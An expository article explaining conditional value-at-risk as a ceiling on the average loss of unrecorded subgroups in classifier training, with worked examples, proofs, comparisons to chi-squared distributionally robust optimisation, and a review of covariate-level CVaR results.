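# Conditional value-at-risk as a measure of worst-case subgroup error, and whether minimising it reduces disparities in classifiers

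## Classifiers, group disparities and conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst-off fraction of cases. Financial firms use it to estimate how much they could lose in bad outcomes. Machine-learning researchers train classifiers to keep it low, hoping to protect minority groups when the training data does not record who belongs to them.

### Classifiers and losses

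A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded features of a case (such as an applicant's income and debts, or the words of an online comment) and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "toxic". Developers usually choose a type of rule with adjustable numbers, anything from a weighted sum to a neural network, and fit those numbers to training data, which consists of past cases whose correct labels are known.

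Fitting a classifier requires a penalty for each prediction, called the loss. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its mean is the error rate. The error rate is usually what people care about, but zero-one loss is hard to train on. A small change to the classifier's parameters leaves most predictions unchanged, so the loss stays constant and then jumps, and finding its exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for zero-one loss. The most common is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one, while zero-one loss penalises both equally, and any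 measure based only on the worst cases will be sensitive to this difference.

Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means choosing the classifier with the lowest mean loss on the training data. MIT's course notes *Classification Fundamentals* describe it as a leading paradigm for training classifiers.

### Why a small group has little weight

Suppose one group makes up 5% of the data. Classifier X errs on 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Classifier Y errs on 9% of the majority and 38% of the minority. Their overall error rates are:

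X: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%
Y: 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 38% = 10.45%

Average-loss training selects Y, although Y nearly doubles the minority's error rate and lowers everyone else's by only one percentage point. This happens because, at these group shares, a one-point change in the majority's error rate affects the average as much as a nineteen-point change in the minority's.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for low overall loss combined with high loss for some small group. Their main example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on minority accents. They cite similar findings for face recognition, language identification and automatic video captioning. They add that badly served users tend to leave, which shrinks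 their group's share of the next round of training data.

The minority's small weight harms it only where reducing errors on one group means increasing them on another. If a single rule can serve both groups well, and there is enough data to find it, the small weight makes little difference to the minority.

### Six measures that are easy to confuse

Error disparity is the difference in average loss or error rate between named groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any named group. It does not depend on how accurate the classifier is on the other groups, so it can rise while the disparity stays the same.

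Demographic parity holds when the same share of every group receives the favourable decision, whether or not those decisions are correct. Disparate impact, a term from discrimination law, is a large difference between groups in that share, regardless of intent. A common way to measure it is the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' shares as a ratio.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro object to demographic parity, which requires the same acceptance rate in every group, on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another. And where groups repay at different rates, it forbids the ideal policy of lending to exactly those who will repay. They instead propose equalised odds, which requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group.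 Their weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, requires this only for people whose true outcome is the good one, such as applicants who would repay a loan.

A classifier can do well on one of these quantities while failing another. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would repay.

| Classifier | Error rate (A / B) | Approved among those who would repay (A / B) | Approved among those who would default (A / B) | Approved overall (A / B) |
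|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 30% |
| Approves all who would repay, then fills B up to 60 | 0% / 30% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 43% | 60% / 60% |
| Makes 12 mistakes in each group | 12% / 12% | 80% / 100% | 0% / 17% | 48% / 42% |

The flawless classifier has no error disparity and satisfies equalised odds, yet it approves group A at twice the rate of group B. Approving more applicants from B until the rates match achieves demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but creates a 30-point error disparity. The classifier with 12 mistakes in each group has equal error rates, but it rejects good borrowers in A and approves bad loans in B. CVaR is an average of losses, so it bears directly on error rates and only indirectly, if at all, on approval rates.

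The literature's terminology adds to the confusion. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and some authors use "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity.

### Why group labels are often missing

Measuring these gaps, or reducing them with the usual training methods, requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but often nobody knows this.

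One reason is that laws restrict the collection of demographic data. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, recount that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally limited what demographic information lenders could gather about applicants, to keep malicious lenders from discriminating on purpose. France collects no racial statistics, as part of a policy of race-blindness. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that the European Union's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. Although such rules make it harder to discriminate deliberately, they also make statistical discrimination more difficult to detect.

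People also decline to answer. Only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, according to Wang and colleagues, and applicants for jobs in a field dominated by the other gender may leave their gender off the form. Partial labels are also not a random sample of the full set. Dong and Wang warn of selection bias when disclosure is voluntary and the attribute is sensitive, as with sexual orientation.

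Some groups are missing from the data because nobody thought to record them. When auditing a classifier of toxic comments, the attribute that matters most may be the writer's dialect. In facial analysis, it may be skin type, which the standard race and ethnicity categories capture poorly. Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition and machine translation, where developers may not know in advance which groups need protection. This problem, which no change in the law would solve, is probably the best argument for a method that does not require groups to be identified.

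Missing group labels can be estimated from other data. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau detected racial disparities in car lending by estimating race from surnames and location. Such estimates can support an audit, but a poor proxy for the true attribute will overstate or understate the disparity. Deleting the sensitive attribute does not work, because a classifier can usually reconstruct it from the remaining features. Hardt and colleagues call these reconstructions "redundant encodings".

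Group-blind training, which does not use anyone's group membership, therefore does not by itself protect disadvantaged groups. Average-loss training is usually group-blind, and it picks classifier Y. CVaR training can also be group-blind, but it changes which losses count. It still needs assumptions. Dong and Wang call problems of algorithmic fairness "largely intractable" without either demographic information or assumptions. CVaR training assumes that the groups worth protecting are not too small and that their disadvantage shows up as high loss.

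### CVaR in words

CVaR at level α is the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses. Suppose ten cases have losses of 9, 7, 3, 1 and six zeros. The ordinary mean is 2. At α = 0.2, the tail holds the two worst cases, and CVaR is 8. At α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half cases, so the third case gets half weight and CVaR is (9 + 7 + 1.5) / 2.5 = 7. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest loss.

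The name comes from value-at-risk, an older measure that marks the edge of the tail. In the example at α = 0.2, the value-at-risk is 3, since only the worst fifth of cases exceed it. If the two worst losses were 900 and 700, the value-at-risk would still be 3, but CVaR would rise from 8 to 800.

Throughout, α is the size of the tail. Much of the finance literature and some of the fairness literature label CVaR by the quantile at which the tail begins, so their "CVaR at 0.95" is CVaR at level α = 0.05 here. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and tail value-at-risk. Royset (2024) lists these names in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* but prefers "superquantile", which was coined to separate the concept from financial terminology.

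CVaR is interesting for fairness because the tail is itself a group of people, the fraction α of the population with the highest losses. No subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the population can have a higher average loss than this group, which already contains the worst cases. A developer who lowers CVaR to some value therefore caps the average loss of every such subgroup at that value, including subgroups nobody recorded.

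### From finance to fairness

The average loss beyond a quantile was already in use, under the name tail value-at-risk, when Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) showed in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* how to minimise it efficiently. Their technique chooses a portfolio by calculating value-at-risk and minimising CVaR at the same time. With many instruments, the calculation often reduces to linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimisation. They noted that the method would also work outside finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the treatment to losses that take discrete values, as the losses from any finite dataset do. Royset describes how the measure then spread to engineering design, defence planning, statistics and machine learning.

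Two lines of work extended this research to fairness in 2018 and 2019. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to limit the highest mean loss of any group without knowing who belonged to which group or how many groups there were. They used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a classifier to minimise its loss on the worst population within a set distance of the observed one. Given a lower limit on the smallest group's share of the population, their objective limits every group's mean loss. They measured distance with the chi-squared divergence, which does not yield CVaR, but CVaR training is also a form of DRO, with a different set of possible populations.

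A year later, Williamson and Menon (2019) used CVaR by name in *Fairness risk measures*. They count a classifier as perfectly fair when every named group has the same mean loss, and they propose minimising CVaR over those group means. When the tail is very small, this minimises the loss of the worst-off group, which they connect with John Rawls's maximin principle. Widening the tail to include everyone gives the ordinary average over groups, which they connect with John Harsanyi's impartial observer.

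Williamson and Menon's version, group-level CVaR, needs group labels. But they also observe that if each case is treated as its own group, the objective becomes the average of the largest individual losses, which Fan and colleagues had proposed in 2017 for a quite different purpose. This individual-level CVaR needs no labels, and it is the main basis for hopes of helping minorities that the data don't record.

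Group-level CVaR is the overall mean plus the amount by which the worst-off groups exceed it, so the objective includes a penalty on differences between groups. Individual-level CVaR has no such penalty. Its tail may consist largely of one minority or of hard cases scattered across the whole population, and the ceiling on subgroup error holds in both cases.

The upper limit that CVaR places on group losses can also fall while the gap between groups widens. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population and has a mean loss of 0.30, against the majority's 0.10, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.60. Retraining could lower CVaR to 0.50 but raise the minority's mean loss to 0.35 and the majority's to 0.12. The guarantee for the worst-off fifth would improve, but the error disparity would grow from 0.20 to 0.23. The definition of CVaR allows this outcome, so whether lowering CVaR narrows the gaps between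 real groups has to be tested on real data.

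## Why CVaR bounds the loss of every large subgroup

Informally, CVaR is a ceiling on subgroup loss because no subgroup of share α can have a higher mean loss than the worst-off fraction α. A short proof also covers ties at the edge of the tail and gives a formula that a computer can easily minimise.

Take one fixed classifier and ten people in two groups:

| Group | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
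| A (seven people) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.30 |
| B (three people) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.60 |

### Subgroups as weights

A subgroup's mean loss is a weighted average over the whole population. For B, each member has a weight of 10/3 and everyone else has a weight of 0, so the average over all ten people is (10/3) × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.60.

The same works for any subgroup. If it makes up a share p of the population, its members get weight 1/p and everyone else gets 0. The weights average to 1, and if p is at least α, none of them exceeds 1/α. Write ℓ for a person's loss, w for their weight and E for the average over the population. Every subgroup of share α then corresponds to a set of weights with

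0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1,

and its mean loss is E[wℓ].

These conditions also allow weights that match no subgroup of whole people, such as half of 1/α. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) equivalently describe the population as a mixture of a part of size α and a remainder. A person with weight 1/α belongs entirely to that part, while a person with half that weight is split evenly between the two. Splitting a person makes more sense if each recorded case stands for many similar people, only some of whom belong to the group. Allowing these extra weights cannot lower the maximum of E[wℓ], so an upper bound that holds for all permitted weights also holds for every subgroup of share α.

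### The worst permitted weights

The total weight is fixed and each person's weight is capped at 1/α, so E[wℓ] is largest when people get the full 1/α in order from highest loss to lowest until the weight runs out. Let q be the loss at which it runs out. This is the value-at-risk, the lowest value that no more than a fraction α of people exceed. The resulting weights, w*, are 1/α for losses above q and 0 for losses below q. People whose loss is exactly q share the remaining weight.

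To see that no other permitted weights w do better, subtract q from every loss. Both sets of weights average to 1, so this lowers both weighted means by the same amount, and

E[w*ℓ] − E[wℓ] = E[(w* − w)(ℓ − q)].

When ℓ is above q, w* is at its cap, so neither factor on the right is negative. When ℓ is below q, w* is zero, so neither factor is positive. When ℓ equals q, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, so E[w*ℓ] is at least as large as E[wℓ].

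E[w*ℓ] is the average loss over the worst-off fraction α, which is CVaR. For the ten people at α = 0.3, the worst-off three have losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so CVaR is 2.3 / 3 = 0.767. B's mean loss is lower, at 0.60. Every other group of three or more people also has a mean loss below 0.767, except the worst-off three, whose mean is exactly the CVaR.

This bound cannot be lowered and still hold for every large subgroup. If the tail contains a whole number of people, they form a subgroup of share α whose mean loss is exactly CVaR. But a particular group reaches the bound only if its members are the people with the highest losses. B falls short because one member of A has the highest loss and one member of B, with a loss of 0.4, is outside the tail.

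The CVaR bound on a group's mean loss falls or stays the same as the group gets larger. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of control under uncertainty, expresses CVaR at level α as the average of the values-at-risk at all levels from 0 to α. Value-at-risk never rises as α increases, so CVaR never rises either. Group A makes up 70% of the ten people, so its mean loss is at most the CVaR at α = 0.7, which is 0.50.

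### The variational formula

Calculating CVaR from its definition means finding the edge of the tail first, and the edge moves whenever the classifier changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this in 2000 with what is now the standard formula:

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[(ℓ − η)+] / α }

Here η is any number, and (ℓ − η)+ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not.

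The proof takes one line. For any permitted weights w and any η,

E[wℓ] = η + E[w(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[w(ℓ − η)+] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)+] / α.

The equality holds because the weights average to 1. The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second replaces each weight with its cap. Every choice of η therefore gives an upper bound on the mean loss of every subgroup of share α. With the worst weights w* and η = q, both inequalities become equalities, because w* gives no weight to losses below q, so there are no negative terms to drop, and gives the maximum weight to losses above q. The smallest of these upper bounds is therefore CVaR.

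For the ten people at α = 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

| η | People with a loss above η | Average excess ÷ 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.300 | 1.300 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.367 | 0.767 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.267 | 0.767 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.767 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

The total is lowest when η is a quantile of the losses. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of people with losses above η, divided by α. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of people have losses above η, and rises once fewer do. In the example, the total is constant for η between 0.4 and 0.6. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that the smallest minimising η is always the value-at-risk, here 0.4.

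The main benefit for training is that it can adjust η along with the classifier's parameters. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising the expression over both together gives the same result as minimising CVaR directly. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as in logistic regression, the joint problem is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

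When losses cannot be negative, the total in the row for η = 0 is the overall mean divided by α. Average-loss training therefore already limits the mean loss of any large subgroup, but the limit is usually too high to be useful. In the example it is 1.30, although nobody's loss exceeds 0.9.

### Where CVaR stands between two other measures

Hashimoto and colleagues limited group losses with a different form of DRO, based on the chi-squared divergence. Zhai and colleagues show how the two approaches are related. If α is the share of the smallest named group, then

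worst named group's mean loss ≤ CVaR at level α ≤ chi-squared DRO risk.

The left-hand inequality is the result above, applied to groups that have names. For the right-hand one, both measures are worst cases over sets of reweighted populations, so the measure with the larger set has the higher value. CVaR allows every population in which no weight exceeds 1/α. Chi-squared DRO limits the average squared distance of the weights from 1, and Zhai and colleagues allow populations up to

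½E[(w − 1)²] = ½(1/α − 1)².

When α is at most one half, a weight between 0 and 1/α differs from 1 by at most 1/α − 1, so every population that CVaR allows is within the chi-squared limit. The condition on α only matters when groups overlap, because the smallest of two or more non-overlapping groups is at most half the population.

For the ten people, the three values are 0.60, 0.767 and 0.877. Chi-squared DRO gives the highest value because it has no cap on individual weights. Its worst population puts about 77% of the weight on the person with a loss of 0.9 and the rest on the person with a loss of 0.8, which corresponds to a group much smaller than three people. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) similarly notes that a family of stricter measures related to CVaR allows arbitrarily small subpopulations, because these measures limit a power of the weights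 instead of their maximum.

Part of the difference also comes from using a larger limit than necessary. Weights between 0 and 1/α that average to 1 have a mean square of at most 1/α, so a limit of ½(1/α − 1) is enough to include every population that CVaR allows. With that limit, the chi-squared value for the ten people drops from 0.877 to 0.786.

### A lower ceiling and a wider gap

Suppose a developer retrains the classifier to reduce CVaR. The last member of A and all three members of B now each have a loss of 0.65, and the other six people's losses are unchanged.

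| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean loss | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Mean loss, group A | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Mean loss, group B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| CVaR at α = 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.65 |
| Chi-squared DRO risk | 0.877 | 0.65 |
| Highest individual loss | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Everything a developer could calculate without group labels has improved, including the overall mean. But group B, which was already worse off, now has a higher loss, and the gap has grown by almost a third.

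One reason is that the largest improvement within the tail, from 0.9 to 0.65, went to a member of A. The other is that the member of B with a loss of 0.4 was outside the tail, so raising that loss to 0.6 would not have changed CVaR, and raising it to 0.65 added little. CVaR over the group means, which requires group labels, would have revealed the problem by rising from 0.60 to 0.65.

The bound still held, because B's mean equals the new CVaR, the highest value it could take. A developer can be sure that B's mean has fallen only if the new CVaR is below B's old mean, which here is 0.60 but would be unknown without group labels.

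CVaR also puts a ceiling on the gap itself. With two groups, the overall mean is the average of the group means, weighted by the groups' shares. If the worse-off group makes up a share p of the population, rearranging gives

gap = (worse-off group's mean − overall mean) / (1 − p),

and replacing the worse-off group's mean with CVaR turns this into an upper limit. In the example, retraining lowers the limit from 0.54 to 0.39 while the actual gap rises from 0.30 to 0.39. CVaR therefore limits how large the gap can be, but not whether it grows or shrinks when a developer switches classifiers.

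### What the bound assumes

The proof requires a lower limit on the size of the groups to be protected. According to Zhai and colleagues, the only information about groups that this kind of training requires is the smallest group's share, but that share cannot be calculated from data without group labels. It has to come from another source, such as a census, and a group's share of residents may differ from its share of applicants. Groups defined by a combination of attributes are even smaller. If one group makes up 30% of the population, another makes up half, and the two are independent, only 15% of people belong to both.

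If α is larger than the group's share, the group's mean loss can exceed CVaR. At α = 0.6, CVaR for the original classifier is 0.55, which is below B's mean of 0.60. When losses cannot be negative, the bound loosens only gradually. A group's total loss is no more than the total loss in the tail, so a group with share s below α has a mean loss of at most α/s times CVaR. For a 28% group and α = 0.3, this limit is about 7% above CVaR. For a 5% group and α = 0.2, it is four times CVaR.

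A very small α avoids this problem but makes CVaR depend on very few people. At α = 0.1, CVaR for the original classifier is 0.9, the loss of a single member of A. CVaR over named groups can likewise depend on a single group. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, averages over the worst 5% of four equally weighted groups and notes that the result is the value for the worst group.

When several people have the same loss at the edge of the tail, CVaR has to count them as fractional members of it. Papers often define CVaR more loosely, as the mean of the losses at or above the value-at-risk, or of those strictly above it. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses "at or above", while Williamson and Menon use "strictly above" and mention in a footnote that they are skipping over the subtleties. Both versions can give the wrong value when there are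 ties. Suppose one person has a loss of 1 and nine have a loss of 0.5. At α = 0.2 the value-at-risk is 0.5, and everyone is at or above it, so the "at or above" version gives 0.55. This is not an upper bound, because the first person and any one of the others form a subgroup of share 0.2 with a mean loss of 0.75. The "strictly above" version gives 1, which is a valid upper bound but higher than necessary.

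The remedy is to give the tied people just enough weight to fill the tail, which Rockafellar calls "splitting the probability atom". Doing so gives 0.75 in this example. The original proof of the variational formula assumed that the distribution of losses had no jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed that assumption in 2002 by defining the tail in this way. A developer who uses the variational formula gets the right answer without handling ties separately.

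CVaR can limit only the loss that the developer chose to measure, and that choice can determine whether retraining appears to widen or narrow the gap between groups. Suppose the losses of the ten people are cross-entropy in a task with two possible labels. A prediction is then wrong when its loss is above 0.69, because the classifier gave the correct label a probability below one half. The original classifier makes two mistakes, one in each group, for error rates of 14% in A and 33% in B. The retrained classifier makes none, since a loss of 0.65 means a probability of 52% for the correct label. Retraining therefore widened the gap in cross-entropy from 0.30 to 0.39 but eliminated the gap in error rates.

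The members of B are better off if only the final label counts, but B as a whole may be worse off if someone acts on the probabilities, for example by setting an interest rate. The ceiling on cross-entropy also does little to limit errors. Every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a group's error rate cannot exceed its mean loss divided by 0.69, but even the retrained classifier's CVaR of 0.65 only limits the error rate to 94%. Using zero-one loss directly does not solve the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, under this loss, a classifier that minimises average error also minimises CVaR, provided that classifiers make no random choices.

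Random labelling errors produce high losses wherever the classifier is right and the record is wrong, so they collect in the tail. Suppose 10 people out of 100 have wrong labels and losses of 3, and nobody else has a loss above 0.6. At α = 0.2 the mislabelled people fill half the tail. If the other half all have losses of 0.6, CVaR is 1.8, although no subgroup of 20 correctly labelled people can have a mean loss above 0.6. The bound still holds for those subgroups, but it is three times as high as it needs to be, and much of the training to lower it will go towards fitting the wrong labels. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues blame outliers of this kind for the poor results they got from CVaR training.

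Systematic errors are harder to notice because they can make a group's losses look low. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, and the records treat arrest as proof of reoffending, a classifier that predicts those arrests accurately will have a low loss on that group. CVaR will then bound the group's recorded loss at a low value, even though people in the group are wrongly judged to be dangerous. No method that uses only the recorded labels can detect this.

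The bound applies only to the population that produced the losses. If a developer calculates CVaR on the training data, the bound holds for that data, but a flexible classifier that has memorised its training cases can have a CVaR near zero and still do badly on new ones. Even a bound that is correct for the whole population at the time of training can fail later if the population changes.

If the groups' shares change but the kinds of cases within each group do not, each group's mean loss stays the same, so the old CVaR still bounds the loss of those groups and of any new mixture of them. A CVaR recalculated on the new data may not. If badly served users leave, as Hashimoto and colleagues warned, and their group's share falls below α, the new CVaR may no longer bound that group's loss.

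Changes within a group are more serious. Mansouri tested image classifiers trained to minimise average loss on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs two classes of birds with land or water backgrounds. Mansouri cut the waterbirds out of the dataset's images with water backgrounds and placed them on new backgrounds. Average accuracy over five training runs was 93.2% when the new background was also water and 40.6% when it was land, although the birds and their labels were the same. A ceiling based on the losses of waterbirds on water would not have been informative about the classifiers' performance on the same birds on land.

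## Which subgroups are counted

In the ten-person example, the subgroup that sets the CVaR bound is the three people with losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. They have nothing in common except that the classifier did badly on them, and by chance it might have been other people. A developer who only wants to protect groups with a recognisable trait can take CVaR over those groups' average losses instead of individual losses. This lowers the bound, but the bound then covers fewer subgroups.

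### Three levels of CVaR

Individual-level CVaR averages the worst fraction α of people's own losses. Covariate-level CVaR first replaces each person's loss with the expected loss of people who share chosen features (covariates), then averages the worst fraction α. Group-level CVaR does the same with the mean losses of named groups.

Suppose the chosen features divide the ten people into four cells, two in each group:

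| Cell | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, first cell | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 |
| A, second cell | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| B, first cell | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| B, second cell | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.70 |

At α = 0.3 the tail has room for three people. At the covariate level, the two people in B's second cell come first, at 0.70 each. The three people in A's second cell, at 0.50 each, share the third place equally. The tail average is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.633. At the group level, B fills the tail exactly.

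| Level | What can decide who is in the tail | Subgroups of share α under the ceiling | CVaR at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Features and outcome | All of them | 0.767 |
| Covariate | Chosen features | Those that the features define | 0.633 |
| Group | Group membership | Named groups and combinations of them | 0.600 |

The three values always come in this order if the features reveal each person's group and each group counts in proportion to its size. CVaR is the highest weighted mean loss that the permitted weights can produce. At the individual level, any two people can have different weights. At the covariate level, everyone in a cell must have the same weight, and at the group level, everyone in a group must. Each requirement rules out some of the weights, and a maximum over fewer options cannot be higher. Therefore

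group-level CVaR ≤ covariate-level CVaR ≤ individual-level CVaR.

The condition about features matters in practice. In the extreme case where the developer chooses no features, everyone is in one cell and covariate-level CVaR equals the overall mean loss, 0.39. Group B's mean loss is 0.60, so covariate-level CVaR is not an upper bound on it.

### Noise in the individual-level tail

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, object to individual-level CVaR because who is in the tail then depends on random variation in outcomes. In their example, a straight line through zero is used to predict a number Y from a feature X, and the loss is the absolute error. In 85% of cases, X is between 0 and 1, and Y equals X plus large random noise (a standard normal variable). In the other 15%, X is between −1 and 0, and Y equals −X exactly.

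A line with a slope of 1 fits the majority except for the noise. Its mean loss is 0.80 on the majority and 1 on the minority. At α = 0.15, its individual-level CVaR is about 1.9, and three quarters of the tail consists of majority cases with large noise, which no line could have predicted. Its covariate-level CVaR is about 1.16, and most of that tail comes from the minority. When Duchi and colleagues trained on each objective, only the covariate-level one produced a line that fitted both groups.

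The same problem arises for the person in group A with a loss of 0.9, whom the recorded features cannot distinguish from two others with losses of 0.3. If the difference is bad luck, averaging the three losses is right, and individual-level training wastes effort on this person. But the person might speak an unrecorded dialect that the classifier handles badly, and averaging would then hide a real disadvantage. One outcome per person is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The bound from individual-level CVaR covers unrecorded groups, but minimising it also fits noise, whereas covariate-level CVaR gives up some of that protection to avoid the noise.

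The two levels agree when the features completely determine the outcome. The more unpredictable the outcome, the further apart they can be, so the choice between them matters more for predicting reoffending than for recognising objects in clear photographs.

### Estimating an expected loss that nobody observes

Covariate-level CVaR requires the expected loss for people with given features, which is an average over all the outcomes such people might have had. The data usually contains only one of these outcomes. For example, a released prisoner either reoffends or does not, and the same release cannot be repeated to estimate how likely each outcome was.

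If several annotators label each item, the developer can solve this by averaging the item's losses. Duchi and colleagues prove that the error of the resulting CVaR estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of items or the number of labels per item, whichever is smaller. Averaging over people with identical features works only when the features are coarse. When the features are detailed, almost every average covers a single person, so the estimate reverts to individual-level CVaR.

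Their procedure avoids estimating the expected loss directly. Write m(X) for the expected loss given the features X. The variational formula for covariate-level CVaR contains the term E[(m(X) − η)+], which they rewrite as

E[(m(X) − η)+] = the maximum over h of E[h(X)(ℓ − η)], with 0 ≤ h ≤ 1.

The best h is 1 where the expected loss exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. Since h depends only on the features, noise in the outcomes averages out, so the right-hand side can use the observed losses ℓ instead of m.

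In a finite dataset, though, an unrestricted h could single out each person with a high loss. So the procedure requires people with similar features to have similar values of h. This is justified if m is smooth, meaning that the expected losses of two people differ by at most a constant L times the distance between their features.

A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the tail is not smooth. Duchi and colleagues therefore replace the average excess over η with another quantity, which in most of their experiments is the square root of the average squared excess. The best h is then proportional to the excess, so it is smooth whenever m is. Because the replacement is never smaller than the original, the objective is still an upper bound on covariate-level CVaR.

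A final step turns the search for h into an equivalent problem of moving losses between people. For n people, the procedure minimises

η + (1/α) × { √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − sᵢ − η)₊² ] + (λ/n²) Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ }

over the classifier's parameters, η and the non-negative amounts Bᵢⱼ. Here Bᵢⱼ is the loss moved from person i to person j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their features, and sᵢ is the net loss moved away from person i, which is (1/n) Σⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ). The constant λ is L divided by a small number ε, which also sets a floor under the expression in braces.

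The penalty for moving loss from one example to another grows with the distance between them. A single high loss surrounded by low ones therefore spreads out and drops below η, but a cluster of high losses has no low-loss neighbours to spread to, so it remains in the tail. If λ is zero, there is no penalty and the procedure reduces to average-loss training. If λ is very large, losses stay where they are and the procedure becomes a version of individual-level training.

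The whole problem is convex if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters. It is also large, because there is one B for every ordered pair of people, or 100 million for a dataset of 10,000.

Because of the smoothness assumption, the result depends on how the developer measures distance. If a minority's recorded features closely resemble the majority's, the two groups' losses will be averaged together, even if the minority's expected loss is much higher. Rescaling a yes/no feature, such as a group label, changes how much loss can move between the two groups.

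The theoretical guarantee also improves slowly as data is added. With the squared excess and d features, the guaranteed error for n cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)). With ten features, halving it takes 2,048 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues prove a faster rate, n^(−1/4), for the weaker claim that the procedure's value is an upper bound on the true one. The procedure did better in their simulations than the theory guarantees. Even with 50 features, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than either alternative once there were more than 1,000 cases. It also performed well when the minority's size was misjudged. When the true share was 15% and training used α = 0.3, the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the ideal model, whatever tail size they used for testing.

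### What the features leave out

The method bounds a group's mean loss only if people with the same features have the same expected loss whether or not they belong to the group. This is plausible when annotators assign labels by looking at the features, but less plausible when the label is whether someone reoffends. Duchi and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the type of crime but not income or location, which affect reoffending and differ between racial groups.

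If learning the missing factor would change anyone's expected loss by at most δ, the worst subgroup defined by the features and that factor has a mean loss of at most the covariate-level CVaR plus δ. In the version of the ten-person example with no features, knowing the group changes the expected loss by up to 0.21, so the bound is 0.39 + 0.21 = 0.60, which equals B's mean loss. Duchi and colleagues include an allowance for δ in their training objective, and in simulations a larger allowance helped when the missing factor had more influence. But the developer has to guess δ, and with a large enough guess the procedure reverts to individual-level training.

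### Results on words, wine and reoffending

Duchi and colleagues compared the three objectives on a set of word pairs, each rated for similarity by 13 people on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained on 1,989 individual ratings and treated each pair's average rating as the truth. All methods had low average error, but on the hardest 5% or so of pairs, average-loss training did little better than random guessing. Individual-level training nearly halved that error, and covariate-level training reduced it further. This supports the theory, but the conditions were unusually good. The researchers could use the repeated ratings to measure the covariate-level loss and tune the smoothness constant with it, whereas most applications have no such ratings.

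In a harder test, linear models were trained to predict quality scores from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines, then tested on white wines. White wines are not a subgroup of the training data, so the theory's guarantees don't apply. Covariate-level training still had the lowest loss for every tail size, from the worst few wines to the whole set, and for smoothness constants from 0.1 to 300. The data had no repeated ratings, so the comparison used the individual-level tail, which should have favoured individual-level training.

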